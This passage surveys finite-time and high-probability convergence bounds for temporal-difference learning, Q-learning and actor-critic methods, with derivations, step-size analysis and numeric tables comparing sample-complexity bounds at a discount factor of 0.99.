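Let Δ(s) = φ(s)ᵀ(w(n) − w*), the difference between the current value estimate for state s and the estimate TD(0) converges to. Suppose the transitions are independent and no feature vector is longer than 1. The expected direction is then the mean field. By the inequality that makes A negative definite, the middle term is at most −2a(n)(1 − γ)E[Δ(s)²] in expectation, so it shrinks the error on average.

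For the last term, compare H(n) with the direction that the same transition would give at w*. The two differ by φ(s)[γΔ(s′) − Δ(s)]. If σ² is the mean squared length of the update at w*, it follows that

E|H(n)|² ≤ 2σ² + 8E[Δ(s)²].

The noise grows with the error, but its coefficient is a(n)², so a small step keeps it in check. If a(n) ≤ (1 − γ)/8, half of the shrinking term is enough to cancel the growing part. What remains is

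E[e(n+1)²] ≤ E[e(n)²] − a(n)(1 − γ)E[Δ(s)²] + 2a(n)²σ².

Finally, let ω be the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix E[φ(s)φ(s)ᵀ]. Since E[Δ(s)²] is at least ω times the squared distance,

E[e(n+1)²] ≤ [1 − (1 − γ)ωa(n)] E[e(n)²] + 2σ²a(n)².

When the features are nearly redundant, the eigenvalue ω is close to zero and convergence may be slow in some direction. If the longest feature vector has length L instead of 1, the step size limit becomes (1 − γ)/(8L²).

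### Constant and decreasing steps

With a constant step a, repeated substitution produces a geometric series, and

E[e(n)²] ≤ exp(−(1 − γ)ωan) e(0)² + 2σ²a/((1 − γ)ω).

As in the earlier linear example, a smaller step lowers the second term but makes the first decay more slowly. Bhandari and colleagues think this justifies the common practice of starting with a large step and halving it whenever the error stops falling.

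For a bound that goes to zero they use steps of β/(λ + n), where β = 2/((1 − γ)ω) and λ = 16/((1 − γ)²ω). The offset λ keeps the first step at (1 − γ)/8. By induction,

E[e(n)²] ≤ ν/(λ + n),

where ν is the larger of 2β²σ² and λe(0)². The user has to know ω to choose these steps, though it can be estimated from the observed features.

Katselis solves the same type of recursion for general decreasing steps and expresses the result in algorithmic time t(n):

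E[e(n)²] ≤ C exp(−ct(n)) + C′a(n).

The first term decays exponentially in algorithmic time, as solutions of the ODE do, and the second is the noise level at the current step size. The bound holds for step sizes a₀/(n+1)^α with α strictly between 1/2 and 1. For α = 1, it holds only if ca₀ > 1, a condition that reflects the slow convergence of 1/n steps. The result assumes martingale difference noise.

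### The likeness to gradient descent

The derivation above is almost the standard analysis of stochastic gradient descent. But TD(0) is not gradient descent on any fixed function, because the derivative of a gradient is a symmetric matrix and A is usually not symmetric. Bhandari and colleagues compare TD(0) with gradient descent on ½E[Δ(s)²], which is impossible in practice because it requires knowing w*. For gradient descent, the inner product of the update direction with w* − w is exactly E[Δ(s)²]. For the average TD update, the inner product is at least (1 − γ)E[Δ(s)²], and the norm of the update is at most twice the bound on the norm of the gradient.

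These two factors weaken the guarantee considerably when γ is close to 1. Without noise, gradient descent with a step of 1 multiplies the squared error by at most 1 − ω per update. For TD(0) with a step of (1 − γ)/4, the corresponding bound is 1 − (1 − γ)²ω/4. At γ = 0.99, the guaranteed reduction per update is 40,000 times smaller for TD(0) than for gradient descent. Part of this gap comes from the analysis. In the one-state example, where ω = 1, TD(0) with a step of 1 reduces the squared error by 2 per cent per update, about 800 times the guaranteed reduction.

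One can also avoid ω altogether. Summing the inequality that still contains E[Δ(s)²] over n updates, with a constant step of 1/√n, bounds the error of the averaged weights. The mean-square difference between their value estimates and those of w* is at most

(e(0)² + 2σ²)/((1 − γ)√n)

once n is at least 64/(1 − γ)². The rate is slower, but neither the bound nor the step depends on how redundant the features are.

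### Looking back one mixing time

On a single trajectory, the weights w(n) depend on recent states, and those states also help to predict s(n). The expected update therefore differs from the mean field, which adds the bias term

ζ(n) = [H(n) − h(w(n))]ᵀ(w(n) − w*)

to the recursion, multiplied by 2a(n). Bhandari and colleagues bound it by going back τ steps, to weights that the chain has had time to forget. They need a limit on the size of each update, so they project the weights onto a ball of radius R that contains w*. If no reward exceeds r_max in size, no update is then longer than G = r_max + 2R.

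With a constant step a, the weights move at most aGτ in τ steps. Replacing w(n) by w(n−τ) in ζ(n) changes it by at most 6G times that distance, or 6G²aτ. Now let τ be the mixing time after which the probability of any event is within a of its stationary value, from any starting state. The transition at time n is then almost independent of w(n−τ). For fully independent weights the expected bias would be zero, and the remaining dependence contributes at most 4G²a. Altogether,

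E[ζ(n)] ≤ G²(4 + 6τ)a.

As τ increases, the dependence shrinks geometrically while the distance the weights can move grows only linearly, so τ can stay short. For the two-state chain that stays in its current state with probability 0.9, τ is 18 at a = 0.01 and 39 at a = 0.0001.

Since the recursion multiplies the bias by 2a, it contributes a term of order a²τ, like ordinary noise of τ times the variance. The constant-step bound becomes

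E[e(n)²] ≤ exp(−2(1 − γ)ωan) e(0)² + aG²(9 + 12τ)/(2(1 − γ)ω).

Roughly τ consecutive observations are as informative as one independent sample. The proof requires a projection, whose radius is hard to choose because the user does not know |w*|. Bhandari and colleagues show that a radius of 2r_max/(√ω(1 − γ)^(3/2)) is always large enough, but G² then grows like 1/(1 − γ)³. They regard the projection mainly as a tool for the analysis.

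### The ODE's Lyapunov function in place of the projection

Srikant and Ying removed the projection a year later. Instead of a fixed limit on the updates, they use the fact that a linear recursion cannot move far in a few small steps unless its current error is already large. After scaling the recursion so that no random matrix in it has a norm above 1,

|w(n) − w(n−τ)| ≤ 4aτ(e(n) + b),

where b bounds the update at w*. The bias is then at most a constant times aτE[e(n)²] plus another constant times aτ. When the weights are far from w*, the bias grows like the squared error, but so does the pull back towards w*, which does not carry the small factor aτ. For small enough aτ the pull is stronger at every distance, so the weights need no artificial boundary.

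To measure the pull, Srikant and Ying take the Lyapunov function of the ODE. If A is Hurwitz, there is exactly one symmetric positive definite matrix P with AᵀP + PA = −I. Let W = (w − w*)ᵀP(w − w*), and let p_max be the largest eigenvalue of P. Along solutions of the ODE,

dW/dt = −|w − w*|² ≤ −W/p_max.

For the noisy recursion with a small constant step, they prove

E[W(n+1)] ≤ (1 − 0.9a/p_max) E[W(n)] + Ka²τ

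for every n ≥ τ, with an explicit constant K. Ninety per cent of the ODE's guaranteed rate survives, and the rest absorbs the bias and the discretisation error. Solving this recursion gives their bound from the first section, with c = 0.9/p_max.

The finite-time proof thus reuses the ODE's stability quantitatively. An asymptotic proof requires only that A is Hurwitz, while here the eigenvalues of P determine both the convergence rate and the largest permitted step size. The method also works when the squared distance to the equilibrium is not a Lyapunov function. For example, the GTD matrix with rows (−1, −1) and (1, 0) is Hurwitz but not negative definite. The corresponding P has rows (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1.5), and W decreases at every point except the equilibrium.

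The theorem requires the random matrices to be bounded. It therefore covers on-policy TD(λ), where the eligibility trace is never longer than 1/(1 − γλ) times the longest feature vector, but it does not cover off-policy traces that can grow without limit.

### The bounds at a discount factor of 0.99

As an example, suppose a chain has ten states and jumps to a uniformly random one at every step. The reward is 1 if the next state is one of five good ones and 0 otherwise, so every state has value 50 at γ = 0.99. With one weight per state, ω = 0.1 and σ² = 0.25, and starting all weights at zero gives e(0)² = 25,000. The target is a mean-square error of 10 in the weights, which corresponds to a typical error of 1, or 2 per cent, in each value. The next state doesn't depend on the current one, which is the best case for the trajectory bounds.

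| Setting of the bound | Samples that suffice according to the bound |
|---|---|
| Independent samples, constant step | 63 million |
| Independent samples, decreasing steps | 4 billion |
| Independent samples, averaged weights, ω not used | 6.3 × 10¹² |
| Single trajectory, no projection | 57 billion |
| Single trajectory, projection with the smallest valid radius, 158 | 590 billion |
| Single trajectory, projection with the general radius, 6,325 | 9.4 × 10¹⁴ |

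The fourth row gives Srikant and Ying's bound, and the other rows give bounds from Bhandari and colleagues. Where a theorem does not specify the constant step size, the table uses the most favourable one.

The algorithm needs far fewer updates than the table lists. For independent samples, one can calculate its mean-square error exactly, and with a constant step size of 0.1 the error falls below 10 after about 40,000 updates. The counts in the table are correct, but they are too large to be useful for planning an experiment.

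In the first row, the excess comes almost entirely from the step size. The theorem permits steps up to ω(1 − γ)/8, or 0.000125. With the largest permitted step, TD(0) takes about 31 million updates, so the bound is within a factor of two. The proof would also work with steps up to (1 − γ)/8, which reduces the count to about 6.3 million. The trajectory bounds are loosened much more by their numerical constants and, with projection, by using a worst-case limit on the updates instead of their actual variance.

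How the bounds scale is more informative than the sample counts themselves. With suitable step sizes, the number of samples grows polynomially in 1/(1 − γ) and 1/ω, whereas with step sizes of 1/(n+1) it grows exponentially.

### Contractive maps and Q-learning

Q-learning has no matrix A, because its update contains a maximum over actions. Its Bellman operator contracts the largest componentwise error, so the same argument would use the square of that error as the Lyapunov function. This function is not differentiable where two components tie for the largest, so the second-order expansion fails there.

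Chen, Maguluri and colleagues (2020), in *Finite-Sample Analysis of Stochastic Approximation Using Smooth Convex Envelopes*, round off the kinks. Their Lyapunov function is

M(x) = min over u of { ½‖u‖² + ‖x − u‖ₚ²/(2μ) },

where the first norm is the one in which the map contracts and the second is a smooth p-norm. A small μ keeps M close to ½‖x‖², so that M still contracts, but makes it curve more sharply, which amplifies the noise. For the largest-component norm in d dimensions, Chen and colleagues choose p = 4 log d and a μ that preserves at least half of the contraction, 1 − γ. The resulting bound has the same two parts as the one for TD(0), and it depends on the dimension only through log d. Going from ten table entries to ten million multiplies that factor by seven. No analysis can remove it, since the largest of d independent averages of n Gaussian samples already has a mean square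 of order (log d)/n.

Their theorem requires martingale difference noise, so it covers Q-learning only with a simulator, as in the analysis of Borkar and Meyn. Chen, Maguluri and colleagues (2021), in *A Lyapunov Theory for Finite-Sample Guarantees...*, extend it to a single trajectory by adding the mixing-time argument. Only the visited entry changes at each step. If the rarest state-action pair has long-run frequency p, the averaged map therefore contracts by a factor of only 1 − (1 − γ)p. The number of samples that suffices for an error of ε in the largest component is of order

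log²(1/ε) / (ε²(1 − γ)⁵p³).

At γ = 0.99 the discount alone contributes a factor of 10¹⁰.

The same theorem helps compare variants of TD learning. In n-step TD, which sums n rewards before using an estimate for the rest, the sample complexity depends on n through the factor n/(1 − γⁿ)². At γ = 0.99, this factor is 10,000 for n = 1 and about 250 for n = 100, and it is smallest near n = 125. For V-trace, an off-policy method that caps the probability ratios in its trace at a level c, the relevant factor is the square of the sum of (γc)^i for i from 0 to n. With n = 100 and γ = 0.99, raising the cap from 1 to 1.1 multiplies this factor by more than 900,000. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend a cap of at most 1/γ.

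Linear features take away the contraction, and Q-learning may then diverge. With a suitable behaviour policy its weights at least stay bounded. Liu, Xie and Zhang (2026), in *Extensions of Robbins-Siegmund Theorem with Applications in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse this case through a recursion of the form

E[z(n+1) | past] ≤ (1 − αa(n))z(n) + ξa(n),

where z is a Lyapunov function of the weights. The last term is of order a(n), not a(n)², so smaller steps do not make it negligible and z is only driven down to the interval from 0 to ξ/α. Even that requires a limit on how much a single update can change z. They obtain the first convergence rates and high-probability bounds for linear Q-learning, but all of them concern the distance to a bounded set, and nothing in them says that the weights inside it give good decisions.

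### The bias that a constant step leaves

With a constant step size, TD(0) keeps fluctuating, but if the samples are independent, averaging the weights over a long run gives w*. In the long run the expected update is zero, and since the weights are independent of the next transition, their mean must solve Aw + b = 0. This argument fails when the samples come from a trajectory, because the weights and the next transition are then correlated. Györfi and Walk gave an example in 1996, cited by Bhandari and colleagues, in which the averaged iterates converge to a wrong limit for every constant step size.

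It also happens in the earlier two-state example, where the chain stays in its current state with probability 0.9 and only the first state gives a reward. Because there is only one weight and its updates are linear, we can calculate the weight's long-run mean and standard deviation exactly.

| Step size | Long-run mean of w | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.862 | 0.97 |
| 0.01 | 1.713 | 0.30 |
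| Limit w* | 1.695 | |

The rewards push the weight up while the chain is in the first state, and the updates pull it back down while the chain is in the second. With a step size of 0.1, the weight averages 2.03 in the first state and 1.69 in the second. The updates in each state therefore act on weights typical of that state, not of the whole run, and they balance at the wrong mean weight.

The bias is roughly proportional to the step size, while the standard deviation is proportional to the square root of the step size. The bias contributes little to the mean-square error, about 3 per cent at a step size of 0.1 and 0.4 per cent at 0.01. Averaging over a longer run removes the fluctuations but not the bias, which only a smaller step size or a correction can reduce.

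### A diffusion model of the fluctuations

The fluctuations themselves are the subject of Forzo, Monzio Compagnoni and colleagues (2026), in *A Diffusion Approximation for Temporal-Difference Learning with Linear Features under Markovian Noise*. They add a noise term to the limiting ODE:

dw = h(w)dt + √a B(w)dZ,

where Z is Brownian motion, the continuous-time limit of a random walk, and B(w)B(w)ᵀ = Γ(w). The matrix Γ is the long-run covariance of the update noise. It contains the covariance of a single update plus the covariances between updates one step apart, two steps apart and so on. They find it with the Poisson equation, in the same way that the ODE method turns Markovian noise into martingale differences.

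For a single weight, the model predicts a long-run variance of aΓ/(2c), where c is the rate at which the mean field pulls the weight back. In the two-state example, c = 0.295 and Γ ≈ 5.17 at w*. With a step size of a = 0.01, the predicted variance is 0.088, which agrees with the exact value. If the transitions were independent, Γ would be 1.49, so correlation makes the variance about three and a half times as high. Correlation can also lower the variance when successive errors tend to cancel.

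The worst-case bounds multiply the noise by the mixing time regardless of the signs of the correlations. The diffusion shows which directions are noisy and how strongly the mean field damps each one. But Forzo and colleagues prove only that expectations under the two processes differ by at most Ca over a fixed stretch of ODE time, for a constant C that they do not evaluate. Their error bound is also for the diffusion, so it explains the error floor but does not give the number of samples TD(0) needs. They list a 2025 analysis of the discrete algorithm by Lee and Orabona that needs neither a projection nor a step size based on the mixing time, although its step size does depend on the planned number of iterations.

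### High-probability bounds and heavy tails

The bounds so far give little information about rare bad runs. With a constant step a, Srikant and Ying bound the moments of the error up to an order of about 1/(aτ) by those of a Gaussian variable. In their example of infinite higher moments, each update multiplies the error by 1 + a or 1 − 2a with equal probability and adds a little noise. The error shrinks on average, but a long run of 1 + a factors can make it large. The first infinite even moment is the sixth at a = 0.1 and the fiftieth at a = 0.01. The probability of an error above x therefore falls only like a power of x, so no bound with exponential tails can hold in the long run.

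Decreasing step sizes can do better. In 2018 Dalal and colleagues proved a high-probability bound for TD(0) with independent samples, and Katselis describes a recent bound that handles Markovian noise through the Poisson equation and allows unbounded weights. *Concentration of General Stochastic Approximation Under Heavy-Tailed Markovian Noise* gives the most general results and bounds all iterates at once. With probability at least 1 − δ, the squared error stays below the following levels, up to constants and powers of log n, where L = log(1/δ).

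| Effect of a single update | Steps α/(n + h) | Steps α/(n + h)^z, 0 < z < 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Always contracts | L/n | L/n^z |
| Never expands | L/n | L^(1/z)/n^z |
| Sometimes expands | L^(2αD+1)/n | exp(L^((1−z)/z))/n^z |

The number D measures how much a single update can expand distances. Worst-case examples show that the form of these tails cannot be improved in general. Tabular TD(0) belongs in the second row, because each update replaces one error by a weighted average of itself and γ times another, plus noise. With linear features, TD(0) can belong in the third row, because some transitions enlarge the weights. A rate of 1/n then requires α to be at least of order 1/((1 − γ)ω), so the exponent 2αD + 1 may be very large.

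The proof again uses projection, but only in the analysis. It studies a copy of the algorithm that is projected onto a large ball around the limit, then shows that with high probability the copy never reaches the boundary and so coincides with the unprojected algorithm.

For contractive maps and steps of order 1/n, the paper also allows the martingale part of the noise to be unbounded, while the Markov chain has finitely many states. It truncates the noise at a high level, bounds how far this shifts the limit, and applies the result for bounded noise. If single updates never expand distances, the tail of the error is at most three times as heavy as that of the noise. For example, if the noise exceeds x with a probability of order x⁻⁶, the bound on the probability of a large error falls like x⁻³, up to logarithmic factors. If updates can expand distances, the tail of the error may be much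 heavier.

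## Finite-time bounds for actor-critic, 2019 to 2026

The finite-time bounds for TD learning assume a fixed policy. In an actor-critic method, the critic's target moves whenever the policy changes, and the actor's direction is wrong while the critic lags behind that target. A finite-time bound has to control both errors at once. The average reward J may also have many stationary points, so there is usually no single θ* to measure distance from. Most analyses therefore count the samples needed to bring the squared gradient norm |∇J(θ)|² to at most ε.

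### Restarting the critic for every actor step

The earliest analyses separated the actor's and critic's errors by holding the policy fixed while the critic learned. *On the Sample Complexity of Actor-Critic Method for Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Koppel and Ribeiro, 2019) analyzes an algorithm in which the critic starts afresh before the k-th actor step and makes about k updates, using independent samples from the current policy's stationary distribution. The actor then follows that policy for a random number of steps, drawn from a geometric distribution with parameter 1 − γ, and uses only the last state and action to update θ. This random length gives each state the weight it has in the discounted gradient, so the update direction is unbiased apart from the critic's error.

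Suppose the critic's mean error after k updates is of order k^(−b). If the actor's step size is k^(−1/2), about ε^(−1/ℓ) actor steps suffice, where ℓ is the smaller of 1/2 and b. For TD(0) with finitely many states and actions, Bhandari and colleagues' bound gives b = 1/2, so ε^(−2) actor steps are enough. But K actor steps require K(K+1)/2 critic updates, so the total is about ε^(−4) samples. For continuous spaces, Kumar and colleagues could guarantee only b = 1/4, which raises the total to ε^(−8).

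They also tried three critics on a navigation task. The critic that converged fastest, an accelerated form of GTD, led the actor to a worse stationary point than the other two did, so in practice, as in theory, a small gradient does not guarantee a good policy.

Wu and colleagues report a sample complexity of ε^(−4) for a similar analysis by Qiu and colleagues, in which the actor receives independent samples. They attribute it to the restarts, which discard the critic's weights even though the policy has hardly changed. However, some of the sample complexity comes from the proof. In Kumar and colleagues' bound, the critic's error appears to the first power. If only its square appears, as in the analysis below, √k critic updates per actor step are enough and the total falls to about ε^(−3).

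Later nested-loop analyses reached a sample complexity of ε^(−2), according to Hamza and Chen (2026) in *Achieving ε⁻² Sample Complexity for Single-Loop Actor-Critic under Minimal Assumptions*. One way to reach this rate is to use a batch of about 1/ε samples for each actor step. The squared errors of the critic and of the gradient estimate are then both of order ε, and about 1/ε actor steps of constant size suffice. A nested loop therefore need not waste samples, but practitioners usually update the actor and the critic together.

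### One transition, two updates

Wu and colleagues gave the first finite-time analysis of the two-timescale algorithm, in which every transition updates both parts. It is the first algorithm of Bhatnagar and colleagues, except that the projection now applies to the critic's weights w instead of θ. The critic's steps a(n), which also update the estimate Ĵ of the average reward, are of order n^(−ν) and the actor's steps b(n) of order n^(−σ), with 0 < ν < σ < 1. The data come from a single trajectory. Besides bounded rewards, finitely many actions and feature vectors no longer than 1, the theorem has four assumptions:

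- The scores are bounded, and both the scores and the action probabilities are Lipschitz in θ.
- The critic's matrix A(θ) = E[φ(s)(φ(s′) − φ(s))ᵀ] satisfies wᵀA(θ)w ≤ −λ|w|² for all w, with the same λ > 0 for every θ.
- After k steps under any fixed policy, the state distribution is within mρ^k of the stationary one, with the same m and the same ρ < 1 for every θ.
- The root-mean-square difference between the critic's limit and the true value function is at most ε_app for every θ.

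The second assumption implies that the critic's limit w*(θ) has norm at most 2r_max/λ, where r_max bounds the rewards. A user who knows λ can choose the projection radius from this bound. The second assumption and the mixing assumption together also make w*(θ) Lipschitz in θ, so a small actor step moves the critic's target only a small distance.

### Two coupled error recursions

Let z(n) = w(n) − w*(θ(n)) be the critic's error. Expanding its square as in the analysis of TD(0) gives, in simplified form,

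E|z(n+1)|² ≤ (1 − 2λa(n))E|z(n)|² + C₁a(n)² log n + C₂b(n)√E|z(n)|².

The first two terms also appear when the policy is fixed. The third appears because the target has moved. Wu and colleagues bound the length of every actor update by a constant times b(n), so the target moves by at most another constant times b(n). The error in Ĵ satisfies a recursion of the same kind and also appears in this one.

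If only the noise were present, E|z(n)|² would settle near the level where 2λa(n)E|z(n)|² equals C₁a(n)² log n, which is of order n^(−ν) log n. If only the drift were present, the critic would trail its target by about C₂b(n)/(2λa(n)). Its squared error would then be of order n^(−2(σ−ν)). Including the starting error, the average of E|z(n)|² over N iterations is at most of order

N^(−(1−ν)) + N^(−ν) log N + N^(−2(σ−ν)).

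The logarithm comes from the mixing-time argument, which must be modified here because the policy changes during the τ steps over which the chain is supposed to mix. Wu and colleagues compare the real trajectory with an imaginary one that keeps using the policy from time n − τ. The imaginary trajectory mixes at the assumed rate. Each actor step changes the action probabilities by at most a multiple of b(n), so at time n the two state distributions differ by at most order τ²b(n). Since τ grows only like log n, the changing policy worsens the bound by at most logarithmic factors.

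For the actor, the starting point is that J rises by roughly b(n) times the inner product of ∇J and the average update direction, minus a term of order b(n)². Writing that direction as ∇J plus errors and rearranging gives

E|∇J(θ(n))|² ≤ (E[J(θ(n+1))] − E[J(θ(n))])/b(n) + C₃√(E|∇J(θ(n))|² · E|z(n)|²) + C₄b(n) log² n + C₅ε_app,

where z(n) now includes the error in Ĵ. Averaged over N iterations, the first term is at most of order 1/(N·b(N)), or N^(−(1−σ)), because J is bounded. Konda and Tsitsiklis used the same fact to show that the gradient cannot stay large forever. Here it also limits how long the gradient can stay large.

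Let F be the average of E|∇J|² over the run and Z the average of E|z|². By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the average of the second term is at most C₃√(FZ), which is at most F/2 + C₃²Z/2. Moving F/2 to the left-hand side leaves only the squared critic error on the right. Inserting the bound on Z and dropping the smaller terms gives

F ≤ C[ε_app + N^(−(1−σ)) + N^(−ν) log N + N^(−2(σ−ν))].

### Balancing the step sizes

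A faster actor makes the first of the three decaying terms smaller and the last one larger. A larger ν reduces the critic's noise but lets it fall further behind. The slowest term determines the rate, so the best choice makes the exponents equal:

1 − σ = ν = 2(σ − ν).

Substituting σ = 1 − ν from the first equation into the second gives ν = 2(1 − 2ν), so ν = 2/5 and σ = 3/5. No other choice does better, because the exponents 1 − σ, ν and 2(σ − ν) always satisfy 2(1 − σ) + 2ν + 2(σ − ν) = 2, so the smallest cannot exceed 2/5. The bound therefore decays like N^(−2/5), and about ε^(−2.5) samples suffice, up to logarithmic factors and the approximation error.

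| ν (critic) | σ (actor) | 1 − σ | ν | 2(σ − ν) | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/5 | 3/5 | 2/5 | 2/5 | 2/5 | ε^(−2.5) |
| 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 | ε^(−3) |
| 2/3 | 9/10 | 1/10 | 2/3 | 7/15 | ε^(−10) |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | no bound |

The classical theorems of Konda and Tsitsiklis and of Bhatnagar and colleagues do not cover the step sizes in the first row, because the squares of the critic's steps decay like n^(−4/5) and so have an infinite sum. Step sizes with ν slightly above 1/2 and σ = 2/3 also satisfy the classical conditions, but the bound then requires slightly more than ε^(−3) samples. The third row is close to the step sizes in the experiments of Bhatnagar and colleagues, where σ was 1. The analysis of Wu and colleagues excludes σ = 1, and its guaranteed rate vanishes as σ approaches 1.

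In these bounds, ε limits the squared norm of the gradient. Making the gradient ten times smaller therefore means dividing ε by 100, which multiplies the sample bound in the first row by 100,000.

### Comparison with the asymptotic guarantee

Wu and colleagues state their result for the smallest value of E|∇J(θ(n))|² among the first N iterations. Like the lower limit of Konda and Tsitsiklis, this doesn't concern the final policy. But the proof bounds the average over the run after a short initial stretch, which is considerably stronger. A small bound on the average rules out the earlier example of a gradient norm that vanishes only at iterations 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, because the average squared gradient there stays close to 1. A user who picks the stopping iteration at random can also apply the bound on the average directly to the resulting policy.

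The asymptotic theorem is stronger in other respects. It holds on almost every run, while F is an average over all runs. It also has no residual error term when the critic uses TD(1) with suitable features. Wu and colleagues analyse TD(0), and their bound keeps the term in ε_app.

The ε_app term can be so large that the bound holds even when the actor fails completely. One example is the machine from the actor-critic section, with the service probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)) and a critic whose only feature is the daily coin toss. It satisfies all four assumptions, with λ = 1, but as before, the actor learns to service the machine as rarely as it can. This is consistent with the theorem because ε_app is as large as 1.5 here, the standard deviation of the true values at p = 1/2.

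### A constant ratio of step sizes

Wu and colleagues point out that REINFORCE, a policy gradient method that uses observed returns in place of a critic, needs about ε^(−2) samples. Stochastic gradient descent on a general smooth function has the same exponent. Their two-timescale bound is worse because the actor has to slow down to control the drift term. If both step sizes were proportional to n^(−1/2), the drift term in their analysis would stay constant. All the other terms would decay like N^(−1/2), apart from logarithms, and would by themselves give a bound of about ε^(−2) samples.

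It stays constant because the proof assumes the target always moves at its maximum speed. Near a stationary point the actor's average movement is small, so the target should nearly stop. Alex Olshevsky and Bahman Gharesifard combined this observation with a small-gain argument, a control-theory tool for analyzing two systems that disturb each other.

The linear example with f = 3y − x and g = 2y − x shows how the argument works. Let c be the ratio of the slow step to the fast one, and let z = x − 3y be the lag of the fast variable. In fast time,

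dy/dt = −c(y + z) and dz/dt = −(1 − 3c)z + 3cy.

If |z| stays below some level Z, then |y| eventually falls to about Z or less. If |y| stays below Y and c is less than 1/3, then |z| eventually falls to about 3cY/(1 − 3c) or less. Applying both statements once multiplies the bounds by 3c/(1 − 3c). This factor is less than 1 when c is below 1/6, so repeating the process drives both variables to zero. The example is stable for every c below 1/2, so the argument gives a sufficient ratio but not the largest one.

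In actor-critic, the gradient plays the part of y and the critic's error that of z. Let G and R be their root-mean-square sizes over the run, and let κ = b(n)/a(n), now a constant. In simplified form,

G ≤ x₀ + pR and R ≤ y₀ + qκG,

where x₀ and y₀ collect the noise and the starting errors, and p and q are constants. The second inequality replaces the constant speed of the target by one proportional to the gradient. This requires w*(θ) to be smooth enough for the random part of the actor's movement to average out. Substituting the second inequality into the first gives

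G ≤ (x₀ + py₀)/(1 − pqκ), provided that pqκ < 1.

With p = 2 and q = 5, κ must be below 0.1. The feedback doubles the bound at κ = 0.05 and multiplies it by ten at κ = 0.09. In both cases, G² still decays like N^(−1/2).

According to *Finite-Time Analysis of Single-Timescale Actor-Critic* (Chen and Zhao, 2022), Olshevsky and Gharesifard proved a sample complexity bound of ε^(−2) in the tabular case with discounted rewards and independent samples. Chen and Zhao extended the approach to linear features, infinitely many states and a single trajectory. They study the same algorithm as Wu and colleagues, under the same assumptions on mixing and on the critic's matrix. Because they use the average reward, they must bound three quantities instead of two: the error of Ĵ, the critic's error and the gradient norm. They show that all three go to zero if the ratio of actor to critic step sizes is below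 a certain constant, with a sample complexity of ε^(−2) up to logarithmic factors. These factors come from the mixing time and disappear when the samples are independent.

Di Castro and Meir's older bound for a constant ratio contains two lag terms that never vanish. If the ratio is small enough, the lag shrinks with the gradient, which suggests that those terms result from treating the actor's speed as a constant.

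The better exponent is harder to achieve in practice because the threshold for κ depends on λ, the mixing rate and the smoothness of the policy, which a user rarely knows. Two-timescale methods don't require knowing these quantities, but the ratio that Wu and colleagues recommend, n^(−1/5), shrinks slowly, taking 100,000 iterations to fall to 0.1.

### Assumptions that must hold for every policy

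The bounds of Wu and colleagues and of Chen and Zhao both require a single λ and a single mixing rate for all policies. For the average-reward critic, stationarity gives a simple formula. If v(s) = φ(s)ᵀw, then

wᵀA(θ)w = −½E[(v(s′) − v(s))²].

This is zero whenever v is constant over the states that the policy visits. A table with one weight per state therefore violates the assumption, because setting all weights to 1 makes v constant. The user has to remove the constant direction, for example by fixing the value of one state at zero.

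Even with suitable features, λ may approach zero as the policy becomes deterministic. In the machine example, the feature that equals 1 in good condition and 0 in poor condition gives A = −p(1 − p). The optimal policy always services the machine, so as the actor improves, p approaches 1 and A approaches zero, where the critic's equation breaks down. Restricting p to the range from 0.05 to 0.95 restores the assumption with λ = 0.0475, but limits the average reward to 1.9 instead of 2. The prescribed projection radius, 2r_max/λ, is then about 126, although the critic's true limit is 3 for every p. Allowing p up to 0.999 would recover nearly all of the lost reward but reduce λ to about 0.001.

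Hamza and Chen prove a similar result for a discounted critic with one table entry per state-action pair. If some action u is worse than another in some state s, no fixed λ works for all policies close to an optimal policy that avoids u in s. For the weight vector w with a 1 at the pair (s, u) and zeros elsewhere, |wᵀAw| is at most the long-run frequency of that pair. If the pair occurs in one step out of a million, λ is at most one millionth. An analysis that assumes a fixed λ for every policy therefore cannot also prove convergence to such an optimum.

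The mixing assumption can fail separately, though the machine doesn't show this because it mixes in a single step under every policy considered so far. A chain with two states does, if the policy chooses the probability q of switching between them. At q = 0.1, the chain needs 18 steps to come within 0.01 of its stationary distribution. At q = 0.001 it needs almost 2,000, and at q = 0 it never leaves its starting state, so no single ρ below 1 works for all these policies.

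Requiring the conditions only for the policies the algorithm visits does not help much. Hamza and Chen object that this is circular, because checking the conditions would require controlling the sequence of policies whose convergence is in question.

This weakness predates the finite-time analyses. Konda and Tsitsiklis also need a uniformly well-conditioned critic equation and a uniform lower bound on the probability of reaching a reference state. But an asymptotic theorem only requires that such constants exist, which often follows from continuity when the parameter set is closed and bounded. In a finite-time bound, the constants multiply the number of samples required, so a λ of one millionth makes the bound nearly as useless as a λ of zero would.

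### Learning from a fixed policy's data

Hamza and Chen avoid uniform assumptions by collecting all data with one fixed behaviour policy that gives every action a positive probability. The actor's policy then affects neither the mixing rate nor how often each state occurs. They assume only that some policy makes the chain irreducible, meaning that it can reach every state from every other. The behaviour policy then does too, because it can make every transition the other policy can, so the algorithm does not have to find or use the other policy. If no policy makes the chain irreducible, no algorithm can visit all states infinitely often on a single trajectory. The chain may be periodic, since repeating each observation a random number of times removes the periodicity.

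Their critic is a table of estimates Q(s, u), which they update by off-policy TD learning. It either multiplies the next estimate by the ratio of the two policies' probabilities or averages over the next actions directly. The actor moves the whole policy a fraction b(n) of the way towards an improved one,

π ← (1 − b(n))π + b(n)π̃,

where π̃ may, for instance, always choose the action with the highest estimate. With an exact critic and b(n) = 1, this is policy iteration, a classical planning method that multiplies the largest gap to the optimal values by at most γ per step.

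Let g(n) be that gap for the current policy and q(n) the largest error of the critic. If π̃ is greedy, the actor satisfies

g(n+1) ≤ [1 − (1 − γ)b(n)]g(n) + (2b(n)/(1 − γ))q(n).

The critic's squared error shrinks at a rate proportional to a(n), but the moving target adds a term to it proportional to b(n)g(n)². If b(n)/a(n) is small enough, each error shrinks by more than it adds to the other, so, apart from noise, the sum of the two squared errors decreases. Hamza and Chen call this cross-domination and trace it to small-gain theory.

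The gap g(n) shrinks in proportion to its own size, which the gradient norm of a general J need not do. Steps of order 1/n therefore give a mean-square gap of order 1/n, up to a logarithm, so about ε^(−2) samples suffice for a gap of ε. This is the first bound discussed here on the final policy's distance from the optimum. As usual with 1/n steps, the rate depends on the step-size constant. With b(n) = β/(n + h), it requires β > 2/(1 − γ), and at γ = 0.9 and β = 1 the bound decays only like n^(−0.05).

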